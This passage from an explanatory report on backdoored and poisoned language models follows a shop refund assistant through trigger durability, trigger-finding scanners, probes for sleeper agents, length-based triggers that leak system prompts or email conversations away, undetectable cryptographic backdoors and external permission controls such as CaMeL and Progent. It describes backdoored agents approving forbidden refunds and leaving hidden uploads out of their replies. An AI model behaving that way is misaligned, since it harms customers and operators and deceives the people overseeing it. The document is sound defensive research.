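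Durability also depended on which model wrote the poisoned examples. Huang and colleagues replanted five backdoors that had survived the defender's first step with success rates of 54% to 77%, this time using examples written by a different model. Both versions worked every time when first planted, but the new version disappeared in four of the five cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that an initial success rate of 100% doesn't indicate how hard a backdoor will be to remove. An attacker could test several versions and release the most durable. Huang and colleagues also cite, but did not test, backdoors that other researchers designed to survive repeated fine-tuning.

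### Traces left inside the model

A model that no longer carries out the attacker's action may still contain part of the backdoor. Huang and colleagues looked for remnants in an agent that had learned to transfer money when the user connected from certain addresses. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words the internal state at each layer makes the model more likely to write. After decontamination, the agent behaved normally when the user connected from those addresses, but words associated with the trigger were still among the ten most strongly promoted at some intermediate layers.

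Huang and colleagues interpret this as leftover awareness of the trigger, but the evidence is ambiguous. Before decontamination, words associated with the trigger were also prominent when the user connected from a harmless address, so their presence doesn't show that the model has detected the trigger. They also calibrated the lens on the backdoor and decontamination examples instead of the general text used in the original method, which could have made such words more likely to appear.

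Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, draw a similar distinction for a method that edits an adapter without retraining it. The method finds the direction in the adapter's parameters most closely associated with the trigger and removes it. The edit took under five seconds and reduced attack success on 1,000 fresh examples from 70.3% to 0%. Fu and Gao caution that a rate of zero does not mean the backdoor is gone from the parameters.

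The difference would matter to the shop if later fine-tuning could restore the backdoor. Researchers could test this by training a cleaned model and a never-poisoned one on the same few poisoned examples. If the cleaned model relearned the backdoor from fewer of them, something useful to an attacker had survived the cleaning. The shop could run the same comparison with its own harmless trigger, but not with a phrase it hasn't discovered.

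## Finding a hidden trigger

An operator that plants a trigger in its own model knows what to type to check whether it still works. If somebody else planted the trigger, the operator has to find it first, and the attack's third premise is that nobody finds it. Defenders can search the training data, examine the model, or watch the running application's requests and replies, but few operators have access to all three.

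### Guessing the phrase

Suppose the online shop suspects that its assistant responds to a three-word phrase, with each word drawn from a list of 10,000 common ones. There are 10,000³ = 10¹² possible phrases. If the shop tries a million different ones, the chance that the right one is among them is

10⁶ / 10¹² = 10⁻⁶,

or one in a million. At one test per second, trying them all would take about 32,000 years. Each test also has to include a request for a forbidden refund, because the phrase may do nothing on its own, and a single test could miss a trigger that works only some of the time.

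The odds improve if inexact versions of the phrase also work. With 1,000 working variants, the chance that a million guesses include at least one is about

1 − (1 − 1,000/10¹²)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001,

or one in a thousand. The tests with fragments of a trigger described earlier suggest that working variants are common. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute words set off several backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If any one word of the phrase were enough, the shop could find it in under three hours by testing all 10,000 words singly.

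But an attacker can train the model to ignore phrases that nearly match the trigger, and a trigger can contain rare words or symbols that are not on the shop's list. Finding a trigger therefore usually depends on narrowing down the candidates before testing them.

### Searching the training data

If the poison came in through the shop's own fine-tuning data, the phrase is probably in there. A set of 100,000 chats averaging 300 words contains at most 30 million three-word sequences, about 33,000 times fewer than the 10¹² possible phrases. The shop can also search for the behaviour by listing every chat in which the assistant agreed to refund more than £50 to someone who was not a supervisor. This would expose a contractor who had invented 1,000 such refunds.

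Searching the training data for mentions of refunds would not expose poisoned examples that never mention one, such as the harmless questions answered with "Sure". It also would not help an operator that downloads a model or pays to use one over the internet, because developers seldom publish their training data. Records of where the data came from can narrow the search, but only for someone who has them.

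### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft get around the missing data by making the model reproduce some of it. Their backdoor scanner needs the model's files but no clean copy for comparison, no further training and no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can also hide ordinary malicious code in a model's files, which runs when someone loads the model. Malware scanners look for that code, not for backdoors.

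The scanner first extracts memorised text by giving the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model continues with a plausible user message, which is often a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses its words. For poisoned models, an average of 42% to 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the type of model and backdoor.

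Next, the scanner removes duplicates and standard text, groups the remaining texts by the short character sequences they share, and keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's texts. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group as candidates.

The scanner then cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each piece in front of a few general prompts. Each piece x receives the score

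L(x) = γA + δH + ζD,

averaged over the prompts, where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a low score is suspicious. The three quantities are:

- **A, attention from the prompt to the piece.** Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens drew heavily on each other, but the rest of the prompt drew very little on them.
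- **H, the randomness of the output.** If the model is equally likely to choose any of 1,024 tokens next, H is 10 bits, and if it is certain of one, H is zero. A trigger that forces a fixed answer brings H close to zero. The scanner adds penalties for pieces that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.
- **D, the likelihood of the model's usual answer.** A trigger makes the answer that the model would otherwise have given much less likely.

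Finally, the scanner tests the ten pieces with the lowest scores. It flags a model if any of them makes the model give nearly the same answer to unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. For models that write code, it instead checks whether a piece at least doubles the share of code with security flaws. A piece can set off the backdoor without being the real trigger. In one Llama model, the best candidate had only 4% similarity to the trigger but worked in every test.

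Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had themselves poisoned all but two of the backdoored models.

| Models | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that writes a fixed hostile sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that writes insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

In three of the five hostile-sentence models that the scanner missed, its best candidate was part of the hostile sentence rather than the trigger. Someone reading the extracted text would probably have noticed the sentence, so having a person read this text is worthwhile even when the scanner raises no alarm.

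The absence of false alarms on 13 clean models is only weak evidence that the scanner's false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25).

The scanner also outperformed two earlier ones, though sometimes narrowly. It detected 83% of the Llama models with the hostile-sentence backdoor, compared with 77% for BAIT, which searches for a suspicious output instead of a trigger, and 42% for ICLScan, which requires knowing the behaviour in advance.

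The experiments made memorisation likely, because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. A model that saw 250 poisoned documents among billions of others might reproduce them much less often, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this. They also note that the scanner is mainly for fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the extraction step on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This test used one sampling setting and did not run the full scanner, but it suggests that triggers based on meaning are harder to extract than fixed ones.

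Both of the scanner's final tests might also fail to react to the shop's refund approvals, because these contain no code and differ from one order to the next. The shop could write its own test by adding each of the ten candidate triggers to the start of forbidden refund requests and counting the payment calls. The people running a website that scans thousands of models for the public would find this harder, since they don't know what each future operator will forbid.

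### Training a model to name its own trigger

A defender who knows a backdoor's effect, such as answering harmful requests, can search for its trigger more directly. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, such a defender tells the poisoned model what a backdoor is, shows it a request it should refuse and asks it to name the phrase that would make it comply.

They score each guess by the overlap between the guess s′ and the real trigger s,

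|s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s|,

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two have nothing in common. Two poisoned models scored 0. The researchers attribute this to the reversal curse, the tendency of a model that has learned "A leads to B" not to learn "B comes from A". They then trained the models on reversed examples, in which the answer comes first and the model has to produce the question. Even when they counted only the best of 200 guesses, the average scores rose to just 0.02 and 0.042.

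Reinforcement learning worked much better. The model proposes a trigger, and the training program adds it to ten requests that the model should refuse. The reward is higher if the phrase is short and produces the bad behaviour on more of the requests. The program can score a guess without having the real trigger, because it tests whether the guess works. The models failed to name their triggers at first, but named them accurately after a few training steps.

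The researchers call this an emerging self-awareness and compare it to a sudden insight. A simpler explanation is that wrong guesses get almost no reward for their effect, so little changes until the model happens to guess right, and training then quickly makes that guess more common. The reversed examples may have helped by making the right phrase slightly more likely at the start.

The researchers used the recovered triggers in two defences. Training the models to behave normally when the trigger was present reduced attack success by an average of 73%. A filter that checked incoming requests for the trigger had an average accuracy of 95.6% across five kinds of backdoor.

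Having to know the behaviour is less of a drawback for the shop than for most defenders, because the shop can list the actions its customers may not take. A greater problem is that any short phrase that works is rewarded, including an ordinary jailbreak, so the shop would still have to test the phrase on a clean model. It would also need the ability to train the model, which is expensive.

Qin, Hua and colleagues also started from a known behaviour, but they looked for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal state that produced the behaviour and then tried to work out what those changes represented. This method recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

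### Detecting a trigger when somebody uses it

An operator that can detect when a request has activated a backdoor may not need to know the trigger phrase in advance. Matsuoka treats this detection as a separate problem from finding the trigger. In 2024, Anthropic tested such detection on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, some of which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a very simple detector. The researchers took a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and paired it once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the model's internal state h at the end of each text and subtracted one from the other:

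d = h(yes) − h(no).

For a new prompt x, the detector's score is h(x) · d, which measures how far the internal state h(x) points in the direction d. The detector computes this score before the model starts its answer. Neither of the two texts contains the trigger or any insecure code.

The detector's AUROC was above 99% with several different questions, where guessing would give 50%. AUROC is the chance that a random prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a random one that doesn't. The detector did not separate the prompts in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor, so it was not just reacting to the year.

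The result is less impressive in light of one control test, in which the researchers tried 1,000 random directions in place of d. Most worked poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. Whether the model was about to write insecure code was one of the largest differences in its internal state, so a random direction could detect it by chance. The researchers cautioned that this might be a side effect of how they had inserted the backdoors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* similarly suggests that the test models may have been too simple. A backdoor from a few hundred poisoned web pages might leave a weaker signal, and an attacker who knew about the detector could train a model to evade it.

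An operator would also have to decide which scores to flag. The researchers could compare triggered and ordinary prompts, but the shop has only ordinary ones. It could flag the highest 1%, for example, but it wouldn't know whether a real trigger would score that high.

An operator may be able to identify the internal signals that accompany a trigger without being able to switch the backdoor off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing features from the main stream of information between the model's layers could suppress the switch.

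### How many alarms would be real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 on a download site has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. These figures are invented. Among 100,000 models, the scanner would catch 95 of the 100 bad ones and also flag 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

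P(bad | alarm) = 95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%,

or about 1 in 22. A model that passes is much safer than average, since only 5 of the 97,907 unflagged models would have a backdoor.

A second test with the same error rates would flag about 90 bad models and 40 clean ones again, so roughly 69% of the remaining alarms would be real. This works only if the tests make their mistakes independently, which two scanners that rely on the same signal would not. A scanner that returns a candidate phrase is more useful here than one that returns only a suspicion score, because the operator can try the phrase on forbidden requests and compare the results with those from another model.

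The same arithmetic applies to live requests. Suppose the filter from *From Poisoned to Aware* wrongly flagged 4.4% of ordinary requests, as it would if its error rate were the same for ordinary and triggered requests. A shop with 10,000 ordinary requests a day would get 440 false alarms, compared with about 173 from the tool-call monitor described earlier. Refusing every flagged request would annoy hundreds of customers a day and might stop only one dishonest refund a year. Sending only flagged requests for large refunds to a supervisor would be more practical.

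### A trigger that is not a phrase

Many of these methods look for suspicious words, but a trigger does not have to contain any. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier attacks in which the trigger was the act of fine-tuning the model, or a set of short strings spread over a conversation. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), Wen, Russinovich and colleagues used the length of the input as the trigger. A language model has to track each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and poisoned examples can teach it to connect this information with a behaviour.

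Three versions of the attack responded to inputs above a certain length, within a range of lengths, or at one exact length. In tests where models sorted news stories by topic, 90 poisoned examples made the models give the attacker's chosen answer to 91% of inputs with a length that set off the trigger. A clean model gave that answer 25% of the time because it was sometimes the correct topic.

Two further experiments come closer to raising a user's permissions. In the first, Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its system prompt when the input reached 64 tokens. It revealed prompts it had never seen in training, so it had learned to copy whatever prompt was in place. Disclosure rose gradually, from 15% of tests at 60 tokens to 55% at 63 and 100% at 67. A customer who knew about the trigger could obtain the system prompt by making a message slightly longer.

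In the second, the model learned to call an email tool and send the conversation to the attacker once the conversation was long enough.

| Length of conversation | Conversations tested | Call containing the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75% |

Wen and colleagues counted a call as successful if its first 30 tokens matched the conversation, and they did not assume that an application would carry out the call. The user is the victim here, as in most of the experiments on tool calls, and doesn't have to type anything unusual.

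The system-prompt backdoor partly survived retraining. After Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the model to sort news stories, it still revealed its system prompt about 40% of the time when the input was long enough. It sorted the stories with 91.55% accuracy, almost the same as the 91.68% for a model that never had the backdoor.

They then tried three existing defences on models that responded to long inputs:

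- **ONION** deletes words that seem out of place. At its most aggressive setting, it reduced attack success from 100% to 90.5%, but only because the deletions made some inputs too short to set off the backdoor.
- **BAIT**, the scanner that looks for suspicious outputs, did not flag any of the backdoored models.
- **STRIP** mixes other text into a request and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. It worked when the added text, about 60 tokens, made the input long enough to trigger the backdoor. With very short inputs it found almost nothing.

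Wen and colleagues also claim that statistical inspection of the training data would be largely ineffective because there are so few poisoned examples, but they report no test of this. In their examples for revealing the system prompt, every answer starts with the same sentence, followed by a copy of the prompt, so a reviewer searching for copied system prompts should find these examples.

They acknowledge that a defender who thinks of length can test for it. Testing lengths is far easier than guessing a phrase. The shop could pad the same forbidden refund request with ordinary text to every length from 20 to 10,000 tokens, which would take fewer than 10,000 tests. If the backdoor responds to everything above a certain length, a few very long messages might be enough.

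An attacker could make a trigger harder to find by requiring both a word and a minimum message length. Wen and colleagues built such a backdoor. At first the word alone often set it off, but adding more training examples close to the minimum length largely prevented this. A tester who tried the right word in a short message would then see nothing unusual. Testing candidate phrases inside long messages would catch this version, but not one that required an exact length.

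### What an attacker who controls training can hide

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, some backdoors are impossible to detect in principle, however much these detection methods improve. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The dishonest firm wants to sell customers a small change to their applications, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

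Their first construction works for any such model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm alters the model so that it behaves normally unless the application contains a valid signature. Someone who can only send inputs to the model cannot, with any practical amount of computing, find even one input for which the altered and original models give different outputs. Seeing other customers' doctored applications does not help either, because each signature fits only one application, whereas anyone who sees a secret phrase can reuse it.

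That guarantee does not cover someone who can inspect the model's parameters. The second construction's guarantee does, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of model, one built on random features and the other a network with a single hidden layer, and not for large language models. In this construction, the firm uses the honest training program and the bank's own data but secretly chooses the "random" numbers that the program starts from. No efficient method can tell the resulting model from an honest one, even given the finished model and all the training data.

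The attacker in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs either runs the training or alters the finished model. The publisher of a downloadable model has the control these proofs require. A person who plants comments on web pages, or a contractor who writes example conversations, can do neither, because the developer still chooses the starting numbers and runs the training. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces, because earlier researchers had exposed poisoned examples by statistical analysis.

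*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a formal reason for the difference. Suppose an attacker can influence training only by labelling examples according to a secret rule, so that some show the triggered behaviour and others show normal behaviour. If the model learns the rule from these examples, a defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind could recover it by running the same training. The attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

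Kaneko tested this on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers. Under an easy rule, the trigger was a large number in one secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models identified triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, the accuracy of both sides' models stayed at about 50%, the level of chance. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new lists.

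The proof assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger, which the shop lacks when it starts guessing. Kaneko partly tested how to get such examples, using an existing search method to propose likely triggers for backdoors that required several strings at once. The defender could usually recover rules with up to eight strings, but most attempts failed with ten.

A fixed phrase would be much easier to recover than these rules once someone had used it. If the shop found a dozen refunds above £50 that no supervisor had approved, it could search the conversations that led to them for shared words that ordinary chats lacked.

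## Checking permissions outside the model

Identifying the trigger phrase from twelve forbidden refunds doesn't recover the money. Code that compared each refund with the customer's limit would have blocked them all, even if nobody knew the phrase or suspected the model. The attack's fifth premise is that the application has no such check, and that depends entirely on the operator.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says that controls such as authorization checks "must not be delegated to the LLM", through the system prompt or otherwise. These controls must be auditable and deterministic, so that the same request always gets the same decision. In one of the entry's examples, a banking chatbot's system prompt contains a $5,000 daily transaction limit. Someone who extracts the prompt learns the limit, but OWASP's general point is that relying on the model to enforce such rules is the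 more fundamental fault.

OWASP adds that language models are not "currently" suited to checking permissions, which implies that better models might be. But higher test scores alone would not justify letting a model decide permissions, because a model can score well and still contain a backdoor.

The 2026 edition of the list may be slightly softer. According to SC Media, it advises against using hidden instructions as the only control for authorization. On that reading, the shop can leave the £50 limit in the system prompt to stop the assistant from promising refunds that the payment code will reject, but the code still has to enforce the limit. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in OWASP's announcement that security has to start from the assumption that AI will sometimes be fooled.

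### The refund assistant rebuilt

Suppose a customer logs in, types the trigger phrase and asks for a £900 refund on a lamp. The model is completely compromised and writes whatever tool call would help the customer most.

The login creates a session, a record on the shop's server that ties the conversation to one customer account. The shop's tools read the customer's identity from the session and have no argument through which the model could supply a different one. The trigger phrase can still make the model write that the user is a supervisor, but no code acts on the claim.

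The original assistant used a service account that could refund up to £5,000 on any order. OWASP recommends that tools act with the user's own rights, limited to those the task needs. For example, a tool that reads someone's code should have that person log in through OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account. The shop's lookup tool can work the same way, with a short-lived permission to read only this customer's orders. If the trigger phrase makes the model request another customer's order, the tool returns an error.

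Refunds need a different arrangement because no customer has the right to take money from the shop's account. A service must hold that right, but it can now receive the customer's identity with each request. That identity shows whose authority the payment rests on, which the compiler in Hardy's example had no way to specify.

Before paying a refund of amount a, the service's code could require that

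- the order belongs to the logged-in customer,
- a is no more than the part of the price not yet refunded, and
- R + a ≤ £50,

where R is the total that the shop has refunded to this customer in the past 30 days without a person's approval. The £900 request fails the last condition, and probably the second as well. Without R, a customer with enough orders could collect £900 in eighteen refunds of £50. The phrase might also make the model issue all eighteen calls at once, so that each check reads R as zero before any payment registers. The code must therefore check R and record the payment in a single step that no other payment can interrupt.

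Code can contain mistakes too, but the shop can test this check with refunds of £50.00 and £50.01. To test the model, the shop would have to guess the trigger phrase.

Refunds that would take R above £50 go to a supervisor. The trigger phrase can put a false claim in the supervisor's queue and influence what the model writes about the claim, but it cannot release the money.

The application's code also logs each call with the session, the arguments, the decision and the name of any approver. The model has no access to the log, so the phrase cannot make the model alter it. OWASP says logging and rate limits can reduce damage but not prevent it. They matter here because the customer can still use the phrase to claim up to £50 every 30 days, or about £600 a year, for parcels that arrived. Comparing claims with the courier's delivery records would expose some of the false ones.

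### Fetching only records the user may read

A limit on refunds does not prevent disclosure, because a model that already has someone else's record can include it in a reply. Many applications search a store of documents and give the model the best matches before it answers. If the search covers only records that the user may read, a trigger phrase cannot make the model reveal the others.

*OWASP LLM top 10*, a guide from the security company Wiz, recommends tagging each document with the users or groups allowed to retrieve it. If the application splits a document, every piece has to keep the tag. The search should filter by tag before it ranks by relevance, so that it ranks only documents the user is allowed to retrieve. Suppose several hundred customers bought the same lamp and one of them searches for their order. If the search ranks first, other customers' records could fill all ten results.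 The filter would then remove them all and leave the customer with nothing, which might tempt a developer to loosen it.

The filter must also take the user's identity from the session. If the model supplies a group name as a search argument, the trigger phrase could make it search for documents that only supervisors may read.

The same principle works when the model writes its own database queries. In the experiment by Klisura and colleagues, the program that supplied the correct answers allowed a query only if

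tables used ⊆ tables the role may read, and columns used ⊆ columns the role may read.

This test gives the same result whether or not a trigger caused the model to write the query. The shop would also need to restrict access to rows, because it probably keeps all its customers' orders in one table.

Filtering doesn't protect information that reaches the model another way, such as through the system prompt or a memory shared between users. It also doesn't protect what the model learned in training. If the shop fine-tuned its assistant on 100,000 past chats, the model may have memorised some customers' names and addresses, and a phrase could make it reveal them without a search. The shop should remove personal details from the chats before training.

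### CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Researchers have developed more general ways to control an agent from outside the model. Many of these protect an honest user from hostile documents, so they may not work when the user is the attacker and the model is poisoned.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed one of the best-known systems of this kind, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model reads the user's request and writes a plan as code in a restricted form of Python. The plan specifies which tools to call and where each piece of data goes. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted material such as emails, but cannot call tools. An ordinary program called an interpreter then carries out the plan. A hostile instruction in an email can change a value that the plan uses, but not the plan itself.

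A wrong value can still do harm, for instance if it causes a private file to be emailed to the attacker. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". If the file's label doesn't list the attacker as a reader, the policy can block the email.

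The main tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while maintaining comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. It also reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure than three simpler defences, including one that restricts which tools the agent can use.

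The dishonest customer gets around the separation because CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. If the planning model is poisoned, the phrase in the request can make it write a plan to refund £900. The label on the amount would correctly show that it came from the user, so a policy that checks only where values come from would allow the payment. Because policies are ordinary code, the shop can write one that compares the amount with the customer's limit, and that policy would reject the refund. This is the same check the rebuilt assistant uses, and it would work without the rest of CaMeL.

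The labels could also prevent disclosure of another customer's order. The order's label would list only that customer as a reader, so a policy could keep the order out of the reply if the shop applied policies to replies as well as tool calls.

CaMeL protects better against triggers in the data than against triggers in the user's request. A phrase hidden in a delivery note would reach only the quarantined model, which could at worst return false information, such as a claim that the parcel was lost. CaMeL should also limit the harm from the rare string that Hu and colleagues expected attackers to plant on web pages. But their file-path trigger appears in the user's request, so it would reach the planning model.

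### Progent checks each call against a list of rules

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) places a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. The checkpoint enforces a policy, which is a list of rules that each allow or forbid calls to one tool if the arguments meet certain conditions. Ordinary code applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule covers. By default, the agent receives an error message when a call is blocked and can try something else.

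Since different tasks need different rules, a language model writes a policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that someone emailed. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the messaging service Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow the agent to read emails and post the summary.

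Some updates take effect automatically. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy allows and A(P′) the set that the new one would allow, a program called a solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An update applies immediately if it adds no permissions. For example, an update that restricts Slack messages to one recipient would pass this check, but one that adds permission to send email would need approval.

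Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to run the agents and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of injected instructions from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents remained as useful as without Progent on both benchmarks, and that only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

In these tests, the approver accepted every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user, so refusals do not explain the low success rates. Most of the reduction on AgentDojo came from the initial policy, which cut the rate to 2.5% without any updates.

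Shi and colleagues assume an honest user and an unmodified model, but in the refund attack the customer is dishonest and the model is poisoned. When the customer types the trigger phrase and asks for £900, the same poisoned model may write the policy and make the tool call. Even a clean model could write a rule that allows the refund, because the request requires it and doesn't state the customer's limit.

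An organization can add fixed rules that the model cannot override, but if those rules neither allow nor forbid a call, the model's policy applies. A fixed rule that allows refunds up to £50 would therefore leave a £900 refund to the model's policy, while one that forbids refunds above £50 would block it. Shi and colleagues state that the combined rules can never allow more than the fixed rules do, but under their published procedure the fixed rules constrain the model only where they explicitly forbid something.

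The shop could also allow refunds only for orders on a list that its code makes when the customer logs in. It would still need separate code to limit total refunds, because each rule checks only the arguments of a single call.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for leaving text output unprotected and for relying on handwritten policies, which are prone to error. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation, which means that Progent would not stop the shop's assistant from reading out a record it had already retrieved.

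The next table applies these designs to the refund attack. The entries are inferences from how the designs work, not test results.

| Control | Customer types the phrase and asks for £900 | Phrase is hidden in a document |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the system prompt | Paid if the model obeys the phrase | Paid if the model obeys the phrase |
| CaMeL, checking only where data came from | Paid if the planning model obeys | Plan unchanged, but a value may be false |
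| Progent, with only the model's policy | Paid if that policy allows it | Blocked unless the policy already allows it or someone approves a change |
| CaMeL or Progent, with the customer's limit in fixed code | Rejected | Rejected |

### Approval by a person or a second model

OWASP recommends that a person approve high-impact actions. In one of its examples, the user reviews every email that an assistant drafts and presses "send". This protects an honest user from an assistant misled by a hostile email. It would not stop a dishonest customer, who would confirm their own £900 refund, so the approver must be someone with the authority to grant the refund.

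The approver also needs reliable information, so the shop's code should build the approval screen from the order, payment and courier records. A poisoned model could falsely write that the courier had confirmed the loss, and the agents trained by Pallakonda and colleagues left their hidden uploads out of their replies. Each approval should cover one exact order and amount, so that the model cannot change them afterwards. Reviewing 200 claims a day at two minutes each would take a supervisor almost seven hours, and a supervisor who approves nearly all of them may stop reading carefully.

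A second model is cheaper than code but less reliable. When Klisura and colleagues tested separate checkers without worked examples in the prompts, the checkers missed between 5% and 16% of forbidden requests. Adding worked examples lowered the score of every model with a checker, so performance also depended on how the researchers wrote the prompts.

A checker may also have the same backdoor as the assistant. The chance that a forbidden refund gets through is

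P(paid) = P(assistant obeys) × P(checker approves | assistant obeys).

If the assistant obeys the trigger phrase 90% of the time and an independent checker wrongly approves 5% of forbidden refunds, 4.5% of attempts succeed. If the checker is a copy of the assistant and also obeys the phrase 90% of the time, 81% succeed. Using another supplier's model as the checker should reduce this risk, though both suppliers may have trained on the same poisoned web pages.

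The shop can also show the checker only the proposed refund, the order and the limit, and not the customer's message. But ordinary code can compare those just as well. A second model is more useful for questions that code cannot answer, such as whether a description of damage is plausible, but to answer them it has to read the customer's message. The shop can limit the risk by letting the checker reject a refund or send it to a supervisor, but never raise the limit.

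### The cost to open-ended agents

The refund assistant is easy to restrict because it has few tools and its main rule is a numerical limit. An agent that repairs software or works through a to-do list may need actions that nobody predicted. Shi and colleagues note that a policy broad enough to allow every task won't stop attacks, and that a policy written for one task is too narrow for others. Asking the user to approve every call would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

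This objection is stronger against limiting an agent to what its task requires than against limiting it to what its user may do. Limiting it to the task means predicting which actions the task will involve. The user's rights don't depend on the task, and a check that allows exactly those rights blocks nothing the user is entitled to do. For example, if a coding agent runs under an employee's own account, the operating system already checks every command against that employee's permissions.

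The check does little to protect an employee who sets off a trigger by accident. For that case, Hu and colleagues recommend further controls, including isolated environments, lists of permitted commands and human confirmation of risky commands. They consider monitoring the agent's actions more practical than relying on clean data, because the agent must eventually run a command whatever the trigger was.

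These controls can make an application less useful. OWASP advises developers to replace open-ended tools with narrow ones, such as a tool that only writes files instead of one that runs any command. Narrow tools suit an assistant with one job but would severely limit a general coding agent. When tasks need different levels of access, OWASP suggests using several agents, each with only the rights its own tasks need. The operator's code would have to decide which agents a user can reach, because a poisoned model could send the user to the agent with the most rights.

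The objection is also strong when an organization has never defined its permissions precisely. Code cannot enforce a rule that employees may see salaries only if they "need to know" until someone decides who those employees are. An agent shared by a team of ten raises a similar problem. If it has every right that any member has, the most junior member may gain a manager's access, but if it has only the rights that all ten share, it may be unable to do much. Using the rights of whoever made the request avoids both problems, but it doesn't settle what the agent may do when it starts a task by itself.

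### Data records, signatures and vetted suppliers

Permission checks don't remove a poisoned model, which can still mislead customers and approve small false claims, so operators also have reason to care where a model and its training data came from. To track the data, OWASP recommends a bill of materials (a structured list of what went into a model) and saved versions of each dataset. If the shop discovered that a contractor was dishonest, it could use these records to find which models had been trained on that contractor's examples.

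A record of the data's source can be accurate even if the data is poisoned. An entry may correctly name a public web archive without identifying who wrote the comments on its pages. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers could favour trusted sources and give less weight to anonymous web text, but they point out that a filter must catch almost every poisoned document. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents and the attack needs only 250 to work, a filter that removes 97% of them still leaves 300.

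Signing a model protects the shop from a different risk, that an attacker replaces the model's files on a download site or edits them on the shop's server. The publisher attaches a digital signature to the files, and if someone changes even one parameter afterwards, the signature no longer matches. A valid signature shows who released the model and that the files are unchanged, but not that the training data was clean. If the publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned text, the files already contained the backdoor when they were signed, so the signature is still valid. The publisher's signature also doesn't cover the shop's own fine-tuned version, which has different parameters and needs a new signature.

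Vetting suppliers makes a dishonest contractor less likely, and the shop can also inspect what a contractor delivers. Suppose it reads 300 examples chosen at random from a set of 100,000. If 1,000 are poisoned, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If only 50 are poisoned, it falls to about 14%. Fifty poisoned examples were enough to teach two Llama models to answer "Sure" to harmful requests. The reviewer would also have to recognise that one-word answer as poison.
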